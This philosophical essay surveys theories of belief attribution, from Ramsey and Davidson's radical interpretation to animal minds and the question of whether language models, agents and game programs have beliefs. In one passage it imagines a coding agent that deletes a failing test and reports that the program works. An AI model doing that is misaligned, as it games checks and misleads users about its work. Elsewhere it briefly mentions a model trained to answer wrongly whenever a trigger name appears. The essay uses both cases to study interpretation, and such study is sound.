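More than one interpretation will fit all the evidence. Davidson's example is a theory on which every name refers to the shadow of its usual bearer and every predicate applies to the shadows of the things it usually applies to. "Wilt is tall" then means that Wilt's shadow is the shadow of a tall thing. If everything has exactly one shadow, this is true in the same circumstances as the ordinary reading, so no evidence about when speakers hold whole sentences true could favour either. Davidson compared such alternatives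 to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which record the same facts in different ways, and he thought there was no further fact about which was right. A representationalist could disagree, since an internal state might be connected to Wilt rather than to his shadow.

### The unified theory

Holding a sentence true is all or nothing, and it leaves out desire. Ramsey's method measures both credence and desire, but only if the subject and the observer already understand the gambles in the same way. In *Toward a Unified Theory of Meaning and Action* (1980), Davidson removed this requirement. His interpreter starts with a speaker's preferences about which sentences should be true, without knowing what any of the sentences mean.

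He used the decision theory of Richard Jeffrey, in which the same propositions have both credences and values and there are no separate prizes. The value of a proposition is roughly how welcome it would be to learn that it is true. If A and B cannot both be true, the value of "A or B" is an average weighted by credence:

V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Learning that you have won either a car or a bicycle is worth something between the two, and it is worth less the more likely the bicycle is.

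The interpreter begins with logic. A tautology, such as "it is raining or it is not", is no news, so its value is neutral. If a sentence would be good news, its negation would be bad news. The interpreter therefore looks for a way of joining sentences, written here as s | t, that produces this pattern. If "|" means "not both", then s | s is the negation of s, and t | (t | t) is a tautology. Whenever the speaker ranks s above t | (t | t), she should rank s | s below it, whichever sentences s and t are. "Neither … nor" would also make s | s a negation, but it would make t | (t | t) a contradiction, to which Jeffrey's theory assigns no value. "Not both" is enough to define "and", "or" and "not", so the interpreter can work out the logical structure of the speaker's sentences without knowing what they are about.

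Credences come next. Because "A or not A" is a tautology, its value can serve as zero, and the averaging rule gives P(A)V(A) + [1 − P(A)]V(not A) = 0. Therefore

P(A) = V(not A) / [V(not A) − V(A)].

If A has a value of 10 and its negation has a value of −30, the speaker's credence in A is −30/(−30 − 10), or 0.75. Someone who already expects good news gains less from learning that it is true than they lose from learning that it is false.

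The speaker provides only rankings, but we can infer something about her credences from how she ranks compound sentences. Suppose A and B each have a value of 10 for her, and C is neutral, with a value of 0, and incompatible with both. The value of "A or C" is the average of the values of A and C, weighted by their probabilities, and likewise for "B or C". If she prefers "B or C" to "A or C", she must therefore think B more probable than A. Many comparisons of this kind constrain her credences and values together.

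The speaker's preferences may not completely determine her credences and values. Her preferences would be the same if A had a value of about 9.1, its negation about −42.9, and her credence in A were 0.825. In general, the interpreter can multiply the credence of each proposition by 1 + V/100, where V is the proposition's value, and divide that value by the same factor without changing any preference, provided nothing has a value of −100 or lower. Jeffrey's theory gives unique credences only if there is no limit to how good or how bad things can be for the speaker. This indeterminacy matters more than the choice of a temperature scale, because a credence of 0.825 is a different opinion from one of 0.75.

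Finally, the interpreter works out meanings by watching how credences change. If the speaker's credence in a sentence rises almost to 1 when rain starts and drops when it stops, the sentence probably means that it is raining. For sentences further from observation, the interpreter considers what the speaker treats as evidence for them. If learning that a white powder dissolves in water makes her more confident of some sentence about it, that is a clue that the sentence means that the powder is salt or sugar. Following the principle of charity, the interpreter assumes that her preferences are coherent enough for Jeffrey's theory and that she is mostly right about her surroundings. Davidson's aim was to show how belief, desire and meaning could all depend on a pattern that an observer could in principle detect. He did not think that anyone learns a language by this method.

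### Why charity cannot be dropped

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that even complete knowledge of behaviour would not make charity unnecessary. They supposed that an observer knows a person's policy, meaning exactly what the person would do in every situation. The observer tries to divide this policy into a reward function, which assigns the value the person places on each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's reasoning, including biases.

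The theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces the policy whatever the rewards are. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any set of goals.

Suppose Ines takes an umbrella whenever it rains. Perhaps she wants to stay dry and is good at getting what she wants. Perhaps she wants to get soaked and always chooses the worst means to her ends. Perhaps she wants nothing and follows a fixed rule, or perhaps she values carrying an umbrella on wet days for its own sake. More observations will not show which account is right, because each can match everything she would ever do.

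Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity does not favour the sensible account. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. Any account that fits the policy must contain enough information to generate it, and "wants nothing and follows this policy" contains hardly anything else. An account that separates Ines's real goals from her mistakes needs more information. The account on which she wants to be soaked is about as simple as the sensible one, since it only reverses the sign of the rewards and then reverses it again in the planner. These arguments are less formal than the theorem, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language that favoured the sensible account.

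Both accounts of the medical assistant's credences, 0.9 and 0.5, assumed that it maximised expected value. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the ambiguity is much worse without that assumption. They conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, which observation cannot supply, and that people must share some of these, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. Charity is one such assumption, and it rules out the interpretation that Ines wants to be soaked but always fails.

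Armstrong and Mindermann write as though Ines has a true reward function that an observer might get wrong. Davidson would deny that the perverse account describes a real possibility, because having beliefs and desires requires being largely rational. If he is wrong and desires are inner states, charity is an assumption that could be false. It is reasonable for people, who have similar bodies and upbringings, but less well supported for a language model.

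An interpreter can still apply the principle of charity to some odd models, such as one trained to give wrong answers whenever a particular name appears in the prompt. If he looked only at conversations containing the name and assumed the model's answers were true, he would have to reinterpret its words. If he also considers its correct answers in other conversations, it is far simpler to suppose that its words have their usual meanings and that the name affects which ones it produces.

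### Dennett and Lewis

Daniel Dennett's version of interpretationism starts from predicting behaviour rather than from language. Someone who takes what he calls the intentional stance treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, the system has those beliefs and desires if this works well enough. In one of his examples, the designer of a chess program criticises a rival program for thinking it should get its queen out early. No line of the rival program states this, but the description helps an opponent predict its moves. Davidson would not count the program as a believer because it has no language to interpret.

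In his 1974 paper *Radical Interpretation*, which shares its title with Davidson's, David Lewis gives the interpreter more evidence than Davidson does. Lewis starts from all the physical facts about a man called Karl, including facts about his brain, and tries to work out Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings. He would determine the beliefs and desires first, then what Karl's language means. Under his principle of charity, the interpreter should attribute to Karl the beliefs that someone with his evidence and training ought to have, even if they are false. The same approach would let an interpreter of a language model use its weights and training data. If all the training text predated an election, for example, the interpreter should expect the model to be wrong about who is in office.

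### Interpreting language models

Even though language models write in languages we already understand, a radical interpreter still has to show that the ordinary reading of a model's words, together with some beliefs and desires, explains what it does. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, judge such explanations by their accuracy, by how many different situations they cover and by how easily they yield predictions. If a user tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, the model will say when asked that Lu teaches students and reads French. A calculation from the weights would predict these answers perfectly, but no person could carry it out. A person can easily make nearly the same predictions by supposing that the model believes Lu is a historian of France. If the model invents the detail that Lu teaches at Harvard, the attribution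 can still be useful, provided the model then places Lu's office in Cambridge. If its answers about Lu, and about everything else, contradicted one another, interpretationists would conclude that it had no beliefs.

Lederman and Mahowald also consider the rival view that a language model transmits human writing as a photocopier does. A photocopied biography refers to Shakespeare because its author did, even though the copier has no beliefs. They extend this view to new sentences. A program that swapped names in existing text might print "Plato was born in 1564". That sentence is false, but it is meaningful because its words and structure come from human writing.

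A model's use of new names is harder to explain. When asked to choose a real historical figure and describe that person under an invented name, GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, although no human text used it for him. On a standard theory, introducing a name requires intending to refer to something with it, and a model with intentions could have introduced the name in this way.

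Someone who denies that models have intentions can try to explain the name's reference by human intentions instead. The intentions of the raters who help with fine-tuning probably don't explain it, since models without such training can probably do the task too. The user's intentions wouldn't explain a case in which a random process happened to produce the same prompt. The most promising alternative is that readers give the name its reference, but Lederman and Mahowald object that this attributes meaning too readily. If a frog evolved to make a sound like "rain" on nights before rain, listeners could learn something from it, but the frog would not be speaking English.

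They count the example as some evidence for beliefs and intentions. This seems right, but the evidence is limited, because a reader can identify Robespierre from the description whether or not the model had settled on him. Further questions would help. If the model is asked in the same conversation for the name of Starlight's younger brother and answers "Augustin", then "Starlight" is connected to Robespierre in a way that the description alone does not explain.

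A chatbot that gives good answers may still lack goals that make sense of them. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that acting only through text does not prevent a chatbot from having beliefs and desires, since a person who lived entirely through text could have them. They regard instability as a much more serious problem. If a small change of wording makes a model behave quite differently, it is hard to see its actions as means to a single end. One reply is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own goals. Another is that the model has a constant goal, such as pleasing the user, and says different things because it does not always say what it believes. The second reply needs independent support, since an interpreter could use it to excuse any inconsistency.

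Coding agents give better evidence of goals. They break a task into parts, write code, run tests and try something else when a plan fails. Goldstein and Levinstein find it natural to describe this in terms of beliefs about the code and a desire to meet the user's specification, but they have reservations. The user supplies the goal, the agent may remember nothing from one session to the next, and its behaviour reflects training, developers' instructions and users' requests, which may conflict. Still, employees also get many of their goals from other people, and pursuing a goal can be rational whoever chose it. The possible conflict is a greater difficulty, because there could be no single set of desires that makes sense of everything the agent does.

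*What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, is an interpretationist guide to the desires of systems like ChatGPT. A desire to predict the next token does not predict a fine-tuned assistant's behaviour very well, even though next-token prediction was the basic training task. For example, the most likely continuation of a half-finished insult is the rest of the insult, but the assistant may decline to write it. A desire to be helpful within certain limits predicts the refusal better.

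Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, make a stronger case for systems that add memory and planning to a language model. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each inhabitant has a file of observations in English. The language model picks out the important ones, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day, which it can revise as things happen. One inhabitant's initial description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited people around the town, asked what activities they would like and used their answers in its plans.

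The goal of a party explains why these conversations took place, which would otherwise seem arbitrary, and lets an observer predict others. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that such agents have beliefs and desires according to interpretationism and to those versions of dispositionalism that do not require conscious experience. They add that an agent's beliefs are plausibly the sentences in its memory file, because these guide what it does. An interpreter could test this by adding a false entry saying that the café had closed and seeing whether the agent moved the party. The memory file also shows that only some systems built on language models forget everything between sessions.

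In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) defend the most generous view, that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent. They start from what they regard as plain observations, such as that ChatGPT understands the question "What is the capital of France?" and answers it. They then argue that having one mental feature implies having others. A system that reliably answers questions on a subject knows things about it, and it believes what it knows. Answering is an action, actions involve intentions, and intentions involve goals. They do not think ChatGPT's mistakes undermine this argument. By analogy, they say, aliens with perfect memories would be wrong to conclude that we have no minds because we cannot recall what happened 742 days ago.

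Davidson's interpreter cannot start by assuming that a string of words is an answer to a question. He has to establish this by finding beliefs and meanings that fit the words. Cappelen and Dever would reply that nobody does this with other people, whose brains are just as obscure to most of us. This is a fair point about everyday practice, but our confidence that other people are answering us depends on how well their words fit the rest of what they do. Critics dispute whether a model's words fit the rest of its behaviour in this way.

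### Error and a shared world

Davidson required more of a believer than interpretable behaviour. He thought a creature has beliefs only if it understands that beliefs can be false, and that it could acquire this concept of error only through communication. Two people respond to the same object and to each other's responses. When their responses differ, they have a use for the idea that one of them has got the object wrong. Davidson called this triangulation and thought it also helped to fix what beliefs are about. When a child says "table", the causes include both the table and a pattern of light in her eye. Her teacher responds to the table too, and their shared response singles it out as what the word is about.

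In a 1990 essay on Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine, Davidson argued that the messages alone do not show how the machine's words are connected to anything outside the conversation. To interpret those words, the judge would need to observe the machine interacting with the things it was supposed to be talking about.

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan raises a related doubt. He imagines Alice asking her friend Bob, and then a simple chatbot, which country lies south of Rwanda. Both answer "Burundi". Bob can check a map, ask someone or argue the point, and change his mind as a result. The bare language model has no access to anything that could show its words to be wrong. Shanahan therefore thinks it "knows" about Burundi only as an encyclopedia does. He distinguishes his argument from Davidson's, which concerned whether a creature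 without language can have beliefs. Shanahan asks what else a system that already produces sentences needs to have beliefs.

A chatbot's willingness to accept correction is some evidence that it distinguishes what is true from what the user says. Cappelen and Dever describe telling ChatGPT that Gareth Evans, not John McDowell, wrote *The Varieties of Reference*. ChatGPT acknowledges the mistake and revises its answer. But a model that accepted every correction would do the same. Accepting true corrections while resisting false ones would be much better evidence.

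### Do the words mean anything?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only because of the speaker's intentions, and that language models lack the necessary intentions. If so, a model's outputs mean nothing and are not sentences that it could hold true, so Davidson's method has no data to start from.

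In the central example, Sita sees something stuck in a window and says it is a bat. She means the animal, but the object is a piece of sports equipment. Most people will judge that she said something false, even if everyone around her took her to mean the equipment. Her intention determined what she said, though such intentions need not be conscious or explicit. For Sita to mean the animal, it is enough that a thought involving her concept of that animal led her to speak.

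Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model has nothing comparable. The word "bat" has the same token code whether it means the animal or the club, and training teaches the model how tokens go together, not what they stand for. On this view, we treat the model's output as we would an English sentence that an ant had accidentally traced in the sand. We pretend that a competent speaker produced it, and often learn something by doing so.

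The argument from the shared code is weak, because the code is shared only at the first stage of processing. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, the network begins with the same list of numbers for each occurrence of a token, but at every layer it updates the list using the tokens that came before. The numbers for "bat" therefore differ between a passage about caves and one about cricket, and the difference affects what the model writes next. The model can distinguish the two uses, though this may not amount to having two concepts.

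Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community whose language has the same sentences as English, in the same statistical patterns, but with wildly different meanings. A model trained on its writings would end up with the same weights as one trained on English, so they conclude that models are not sensitive to meaning. However, the patterns in English depend partly on the world. People write that ice melts in the sun because it does. Speakers of the other language would have to live in a very different world or say very strange things about this one. Still, the example shows that text alone might fit more than one subject matter, which was also Davidson's worry about Turing's test.

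Other philosophers deny that a model's words are meaningful only if the model itself has intentions. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, hold that existing theories of human language apply to chatbots, since even people sometimes produce words that differ from what they have in mind. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* traces the reference of a model's names to the intentions behind its design. Lederman and Mahowald had objected to proposals of this kind. If one team built a model to measure the probabilities of sentences and another built the same model as a chatbot, they argued, it would be odd if only the chatbot's words had meaning.

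Neither result would settle whether models have beliefs. A photocopy can be meaningful even though the copier believes nothing. Conversely, Goldstein and Levinstein point out that someone who recites French phonetically still has beliefs, even if the words he utters mean nothing. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye were right, an interpreter could not use a model's words as evidence but could still, on Dennett's approach, consider what it does with tools.

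### What tools and perception add

Tools give an agent and its interpreter a partly shared world. Suppose a coding agent writes that a function now handles empty files, runs a test, gets an error and changes the function. The interpreter can open the same file and run the same test to compare what the agent writes with the state of the program, as Davidson's interpreter compared Kurt's sentences with the weather. But this shared world does not include the drugs and patients that the same model might write about.

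Cameras extend this to ordinary objects. But in *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan points out that a model trained on captioned images might say "dog" because there is a kennel in the picture. An interpreter could test for this by showing it an empty kennel. Shanahan thinks talk of belief would be less problematic if such a system checked its statements against the image and learned from its failures. He also discusses SayCan, a robot in which a language model proposes actions, such as finding a sponge, while a separate module judges from the robot's sensors whether they are possible. He recommends caution even there, because the robot used language in only a very limited way and had learned it from text instead of among other speakers.

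Having the concept of error takes more than correcting errors. A thermostat corrects the temperature of a room without any idea of being wrong. An agent that writes "I thought the fault was in the login code, but the log shows otherwise" has at least marked the difference between what it took to be true and what is true. The evidence is better if the agent can also use this distinction, for instance by predicting that a colleague who has not seen the log will start with the login code. A chatbot without tools could make this prediction too, so tools matter less for this than for helping the agent find its own mistakes.

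Giving a model tools or cameras does not change how it first acquired its words, which Davidson thought mattered. In a 1986 lecture he imagined lightning striking a swamp and creating an exact physical copy of him. He said the copy would have no thoughts, because it had not learned its words by interacting with the things they stand for. A language model does have a history of learning words, but a second-hand one, since it learned "rain" from the writings of people who had experienced rain. Davidson's remarks do not clearly settle whether that is enough. On Dennett's view this history doesn't matter, because only the pattern of behaviour counts.

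An interpreter of a coding agent also needs charity about its desires. Suppose the agent deletes a failing test and reports that the program works. It may believe the test was faulty, or it may believe the program is broken and want the report to look good. If it also deletes tests it has just described as correct, the interpreter has reason to prefer the less flattering explanation.

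## Why belief without words is vaguer

Ramsey's method requires a subject who understands gambles, and Davidson's requires one who speaks. Most animals and many AI systems, such as chess programs, do neither. An observer can often tell that an animal believes something without being able to say exactly what.

### A chicken, a cat and a dog

In his half of Ramsey and Moore's *Facts and Propositions* (1927), Ramsey observed that "belief" is an ambiguous word. When we say a chicken believes that a certain kind of caterpillar is poisonous, we may mean only that it has had bad experiences with them and now avoids them. He thought the pragmatists might be right about beliefs of this kind. On their account, avoiding the caterpillars counts as believing that they are poisonous because avoiding them is useful if and only if they are poisonous. Ramsey then turned to beliefs that people express in words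 or other symbols, which he thought more suitable for logical criticism.

Ramsey said that an exact analysis of the chicken's belief that the caterpillars are poisonous would be very difficult, though he did not call the belief vague. One difficulty is that avoiding the caterpillars is useful if and only if they are poisonous, but the same is true of "they would make the chicken ill" and "they contain something its body cannot cope with". Any proposition that is true in the same circumstances passes the pragmatist test equally well.

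Bertrand Russell came closer to the general claim in *My Philosophical Development* (1959). A person who sees a dog may say "dog", whereas a cat bristles, arches its back and hisses. Russell thought the cat's reaction expressed a belief just as much as the word did. But he added that words can be more precise than any non-verbal state embodying the same belief. Some beliefs seemed to him to need words. For example, he could not see how anyone without language could believe that a circle's circumference is about 3.14159 times its diameter.

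The example of the dog comes from the philosopher Norman Malcolm, and Davidson used it twice. In *Thought and Talk* (1975), the dog chases a squirrel and barks up the wrong tree. In *Rational Animals* (1982), Davidson quotes a fuller version, in which the neighbour's cat runs towards an oak, swerves at the last moment and climbs a maple. The dog misses the swerve, paws at the oak and barks into its branches. Anyone watching would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. This description is hard to avoid because there is no cat in the oak for the dog to react to.

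### How sentences separate the candidates

Suppose the oak is the oldest tree in the garden. The dog's behaviour then fits all of these propositions:

- The cat is in the oak.
- The cat is in this tree.
- A small furry animal is in this tree.
- The thing I was chasing is up there.
- The cat is in the oldest tree in the garden.

A dog that believed any of them, and wanted to catch what it was chasing, would paw at the trunk and bark.

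Now suppose a girl called Nora is also chasing the cat and makes the same mistake. She runs to the oak and peers up into it, which is consistent with all five candidate beliefs. When someone questions her, she agrees that the cat is in this tree but denies that it is in an oak, because she thinks the tree is a beech. When asked whether it is in the oldest tree in the garden, she says she doesn't know which tree that is. Her answers rule out two of the five candidates, although either belief would have sent her to the same tree.

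An action is evidence of a belief only because the belief makes the action worth doing. Nora should look for the cat in the same place whether she thinks the tree is an oak or a beech, so where she looks doesn't show which she believes. The parts of a sentence can be changed separately, so a questioner can ask her about the same sentence, changing only "oak" to "beech", and see whether her answer changes.

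Bennett (1988), in *Thoughtful Brutes*, points out that animals' natural signals lack this structure. Vervet monkeys have a different warning cry for each of three kinds of predator, but each cry is a complete message with no separately meaningful parts. Honeybees can indicate many directions by changing the angle of their dance, so the dance can show precisely where food is. But it has no part that an observer could change to find out what the bee takes the food to be.

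Experiments can shorten the list of candidate beliefs without using words. Russell (1926), in *Theory of Knowledge*, noted that a single piece of behaviour usually involves several beliefs, and that an observer has to vary the surroundings to separate them. Language can separate them in people, but he thought doing so would be very difficult with animals. An experimenter could pull a furry toy up a tree on a string. If the dog barks at the toy and never treats it differently from the cat, "the cat" is too specific to describe the dog's belief. If the dog never responds to differences in the ages of trees, we can also drop "the oldest tree". But experiments cannot distinguish between two propositions if the difference between them affects nothing the dog can perceive or wants.

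### Two names for one thing

Replacing a name in a report of someone's belief with another term for the same thing can make the report false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* gives the example of Sam, who believes that Benjamin Franklin invented bifocals but not that the first postmaster general of the United States did. Franklin was the first postmaster general, but Sam may not know that. He would then agree with one sentence and not the other, so the two reports describe different beliefs. Ramsey similarly pointed out in 1927 that someone can be aware that Caesar died without knowing that he was murdered, though his death and his murder were the same event.

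Changing the name used in a report of the dog's belief seems to make no difference. Davidson asks whether the dog thinks the cat went up the oldest tree in sight or the same tree it went up last time. If both descriptions fit the oak, it is hard to find any fact about the dog that would make one report true and the other false. Davidson concluded that without speech we have too little evidence for the fine distinctions we usually make when we attribute thoughts.

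David Armstrong argued in 1973 that ordinary reports of a dog's beliefs identify what the dog is thinking about without describing how the dog thinks of it. Philosophers call these de re reports, as distinct from de dicto reports, which do describe how the subject thinks of something. When we say that the dog thinks the cat is up the oak, we use our own words to pick out the cat and the tree. On this reading, if the oak is also the oldest tree, we could just as well say "the oldest tree".

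Davidson also challenged the de re report. He asked what makes the dog's belief about a cat, and not about the surface of a cat or a cat-like appearance. He thought the dog would need many general beliefs, for instance that cats are solid, last through time and move by themselves. He also thought that only speech could give us adequate grounds for attributing these beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some critics find this absurd, because no two people share all their beliefs about cats, so it would seem to follow that no two people ever have beliefs about the same animal. That objection works only if Davidson required everyone to have the same stock of beliefs, and he could have required only a large one. A better reply is that the dog's behaviour supports attributing some of the general beliefs to it. It barks at a cat it cannot see, which suggests that it expects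 cats to go on existing when they are out of sight.

### Vague content, imprecise credence and no belief

A dog with a vague belief can still be confident. It may bark up the tree for twenty minutes with every sign of confidence, even if no fact settles whether it believes there is a cat up there or a small furry animal. This is content vagueness, the lack of a fact about exactly which proposition the subject believes. In 1926 Russell distinguished the precision of knowledge from its certainty and observed that more of one tends to mean less of the other, because a vague claim such as "There is an animal up there" is more likely to be true than a precise one such as "There is a tabby cat on the third branch".

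Omar's opinion about whether it will rain in his town tomorrow has the opposite problem, because its content is clear but its strength is not. An observer offers him tickets that pay $1 if it rains. He buys one at 40 cents and refuses one at 70 cents, so if he bets by expected value, his credence is between 0.4 and 0.7. He also buys at 50 cents and refuses at 60 cents, which narrows the range to between 0.5 and 0.6. If the observer can make no more offers, the evidence confines Omar's credence only to that range, and such a credence is called imprecise.

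More offers might not produce a single number. Suppose Omar refuses to buy or sell tickets at any price from 52 to 58 cents. Refusing to buy at 53 cents implies that his credence is no higher than 0.53, but refusing to sell at 57 cents implies that it is at least 0.57, so no single credence fits both refusals. He may dislike betting, or the most accurate description of his opinion may be a range.

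It may also be unclear whether there is any belief at all. A dog trained to paw at the nearest tree whenever its trainer whistles may look just like Malcolm's dog, but there is no reason to credit it with a belief about a cat. An observer could tell the two apart by letting the cat walk across the lawn in full view. Malcolm's dog should leave the tree, while the trained dog will keep pawing if it is responding only to the whistle. Describing the content of the supposed belief more precisely would not help to settle whether the dog has one.

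Our inability to say exactly what a dog believes does not show that it believes nothing, just as a cloud's lack of an exact edge does not show that there is no cloud. This mistake is common in arguments about animals.

The nature of this vagueness depends on what belief is. Interpretationists can say that if two propositions make equally good sense of everything the dog does and would do, there is no further fact about which one it believes. Representationalists can say that something in the dog's brain might determine which one it believes, in which case only the evidence is vague. Jerry Fodor, for example, held that thinking takes place in an inner language, which a creature could have without speaking a public one.

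### Davidson's argument that belief requires language

In *Thought and Talk*, Davidson argued that a creature cannot have thoughts unless it interprets the speech of others. He did not mean that thinking is silent speech, and he allowed that speakers can have thoughts they cannot put into words. He relied on holism, as in his defence of charity. Someone cannot even wonder whether a gun is loaded without a network of other beliefs, such as that a gun is a weapon.

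Without speech, it is hard to find evidence that a dog has such a network, and this weakens the case for attributing particular thoughts to it. It does not prove that the dog has no thoughts. Davidson denied relying on the principle that what we cannot verify cannot exist, so he needed another argument for that stronger conclusion.

In *Rational Animals*, Davidson argued that a creature must have the concept of belief to have any beliefs, and must have language to have that concept. Malcolm had held that a dog could believe the cat was up the tree, and that language was required only to reflect on such a belief. Davidson denied that a creature could have beliefs without being able to think about them.

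He supported the first step with an example about surprise. Suppose he believes there is a coin in his pocket, then empties it and finds none. He could be startled without having had any beliefs, but surprise, in his view, requires him to notice a contrast between what he believed and what he now believes. He must therefore come to believe that his earlier belief was false, which is a belief about a belief. He also thought that no creature could have a general stock of beliefs without being open to such surprises.

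The second step relies on his claim that the concept of error comes only from communication. He admitted he could not prove this, but he did not see how else a creature could acquire the concept.

### Surprise without words

Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, tests this argument against experiments on infants. In a study by Karen Wynn, five-month-olds watched an experimenter put one toy behind a screen and then another. The screen came down to reveal either two toys or only one. The infants looked longer when there was only one, as though they had expected two. If this is surprise, a creature can be surprised without having language. If Davidson is also right that surprise requires the concept of belief, then infants have that concept before they can speak.

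Davidson could reply that the infants were merely startled, or that some process in them detected a mismatch without their thinking about their earlier beliefs. Peter Carruthers has proposed that all surprise works roughly like this. In the coin example, a mechanism compares "there is a coin in my pocket" with "there is no coin in my pocket". The conflict makes the person more alert, widens his eyes and draws his attention to the pocket. Surprise is his awareness of these changes, which doesn't require any thought about his own beliefs.

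If Carruthers is right, surprise does not require the concept of belief, and Davidson's first step loses its support. If surprise always involves a belief about a belief, looking times alone cannot show that infants are surprised. But then it is no longer obvious that every believer must be capable of surprise, since a creature might replace a false belief with a true one without being surprised.

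Young children also make the first step hard to accept. Roskies observes that two- and three-year-olds say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", but most psychologists hold that children do not fully grasp that beliefs can be false until they are about four. It would be odd to deny that they have beliefs before then. Some researchers think that infants understand false belief much earlier, but this would be evidence against Davidson's second step, because those infants do not yet speak. Davidson may have meant a less demanding concept, the difference between how things are and how one takes them to be, but Roskies argues that he gives no good reason to think this requires language either.

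The philosopher Donald Weiss describes a more elaborate case. Arthur, a superdog from another planet, hatches on Earth and grows up alone without language, while people watch him through one-way mirrors. One day he heats a piece of metal and finds that he still can't hammer it into shape. He paces, sits motionless for a quarter of an hour, then leaps up, piles more wood on the fire and succeeds. Davidson accepted that if Arthur was surprised, he had reflective thoughts, but objected that Weiss's description assumed what it was meant to prove. That objection is fair for this single episode. But if Arthur went on to test new metals at several temperatures before relying on them, it would be hard to explain his behaviour without supposing that he had learned he could be wrong.

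### Beliefs and opinions

Many philosophers have defended animal belief by giving up the idea that what a creature believes must match a sentence. Ruth Barcan Marcus held that we believe states of affairs, or ways the world might be, and that believing one means being disposed to act as if it obtains. On this view, a thirsty man and a thirsty dog who both run towards a mirage can believe the same thing, though only the man could put the belief into words.

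In *Do Animals Have Beliefs?* (1979), Stephen Stich argued that a dog has inner states that interact with its desires and perceptions much as our beliefs do. But we identify a belief by its content, and a dog that digs up a bone knows so little of what we know about bones that no sentence of ours seems to capture what it believes. Stich concluded that animals have beliefs to some extent and to some extent do not. This conclusion gives great weight to content, whereas someone who mainly wants to predict where the dog will dig can accept a rough description of what it believes.

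In his 1978 essay *How to Change Your Mind*, Daniel Dennett used "belief" for the states that animals share with us and "opinion" for a commitment to the truth of a sentence, which only a language user can have. An opinion can be as precise as the sentence. For example, a baker who learned at school that π is about 3.14159 has that opinion, but when she cuts a ribbon to go round a cake, she may rely only on a rough belief that the distance round is a bit more than three times the distance across.

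Some kinds of belief may also be impossible to show without language. Bennett thinks it is a plain fact that many animals have beliefs. But if a dog hides from a man who resembles someone who kicked it yesterday, it need not be thinking about yesterday. The kick may have caused it to believe that this man is dangerous. Even if the dog always hides from such men, it need not have the general thought that they are all dangerous. Bennett suspects that only language can show that a creature has general thoughts or thoughts about the past, though he regards the question as open.

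### AI systems without language

A game-playing program can produce an exact number whose content is vague. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself. For any position, its network estimates the result on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, with 0 for a draw. If it gives White 0.62, anyone with access to the program can read that number to many decimal places, but its meaning is less clear.

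The program's value of 0.62 for White could be a forecast of White's average result in games between copies of the program, or an estimate of the result if both sides played perfectly. These can differ in an endgame that is a draw with perfect play but that White usually wins when the program plays itself. There, 0.62 might be accurate as a forecast of the program's own games but would be too high as an estimate for perfect play. The program's moves may not show which reading is right, since it will prefer positions with higher numbers on either one. Developers trained the network on the results of its own games, which favours the forecast reading if a system's history helps determine what its states are about.

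Even on that reading, the number does not determine the program's credence that White will win. An average of 0.62 could come from winning 62% of games and drawing the rest, or from winning 81% and losing 19%.

Choices can reveal much more about a system that pursues many different goals. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved that an observer can recover an approximate model of an agent's environment from its choices if the agent is competent at a wide enough range of goals. The model gives the probability that each action will lead from one state to another. The theorem covers environments with a finite number of states, where these probabilities stay fixed and the agent can get from any state to any other.

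Suppose a warehouse robot has a probability p of reaching the loading bay when it turns left at a certain junction. An observer tells it to make the turn N times. To succeed, the robot must commit at the start to reaching the bay either at most k times or more than k times, and then do so. Its first move shows which it has chosen. A competent robot will choose the more likely outcome. The observer repeats this with larger values of k until the robot switches from "more than k" to "at most k". At that point, k/N is an estimate of p.

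The robot need not be perfect. If its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible, the estimate differs from p by no more than

√[2p(1 − p) / (N(1 − δ))].

When p is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for 100 turns and 0.02 for 1,000. The method resembles Ramsey's use of gambles, with goals in place of prizes. It is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone cannot separate goals from mistakes, because here the observer sets the goals and assumes that the robot is good at achieving them. The theorem that gives these error bounds does not extend to agents that are competent only at immediate goals, which do not need such a model.

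The theorem makes the probabilities more precise but leaves the content of the beliefs as vague as before. The observer chose to describe one of the states as "the loading bay". If the loading bay is also the coldest room in the building, any goal that requires reaching one requires reaching the other, so we cannot tell from the robot's choices which description is closer to how it represents the place.

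Internal records can sometimes narrow the content of a belief further. In March 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unidentified object, but never as a pedestrian. When the classification changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path.

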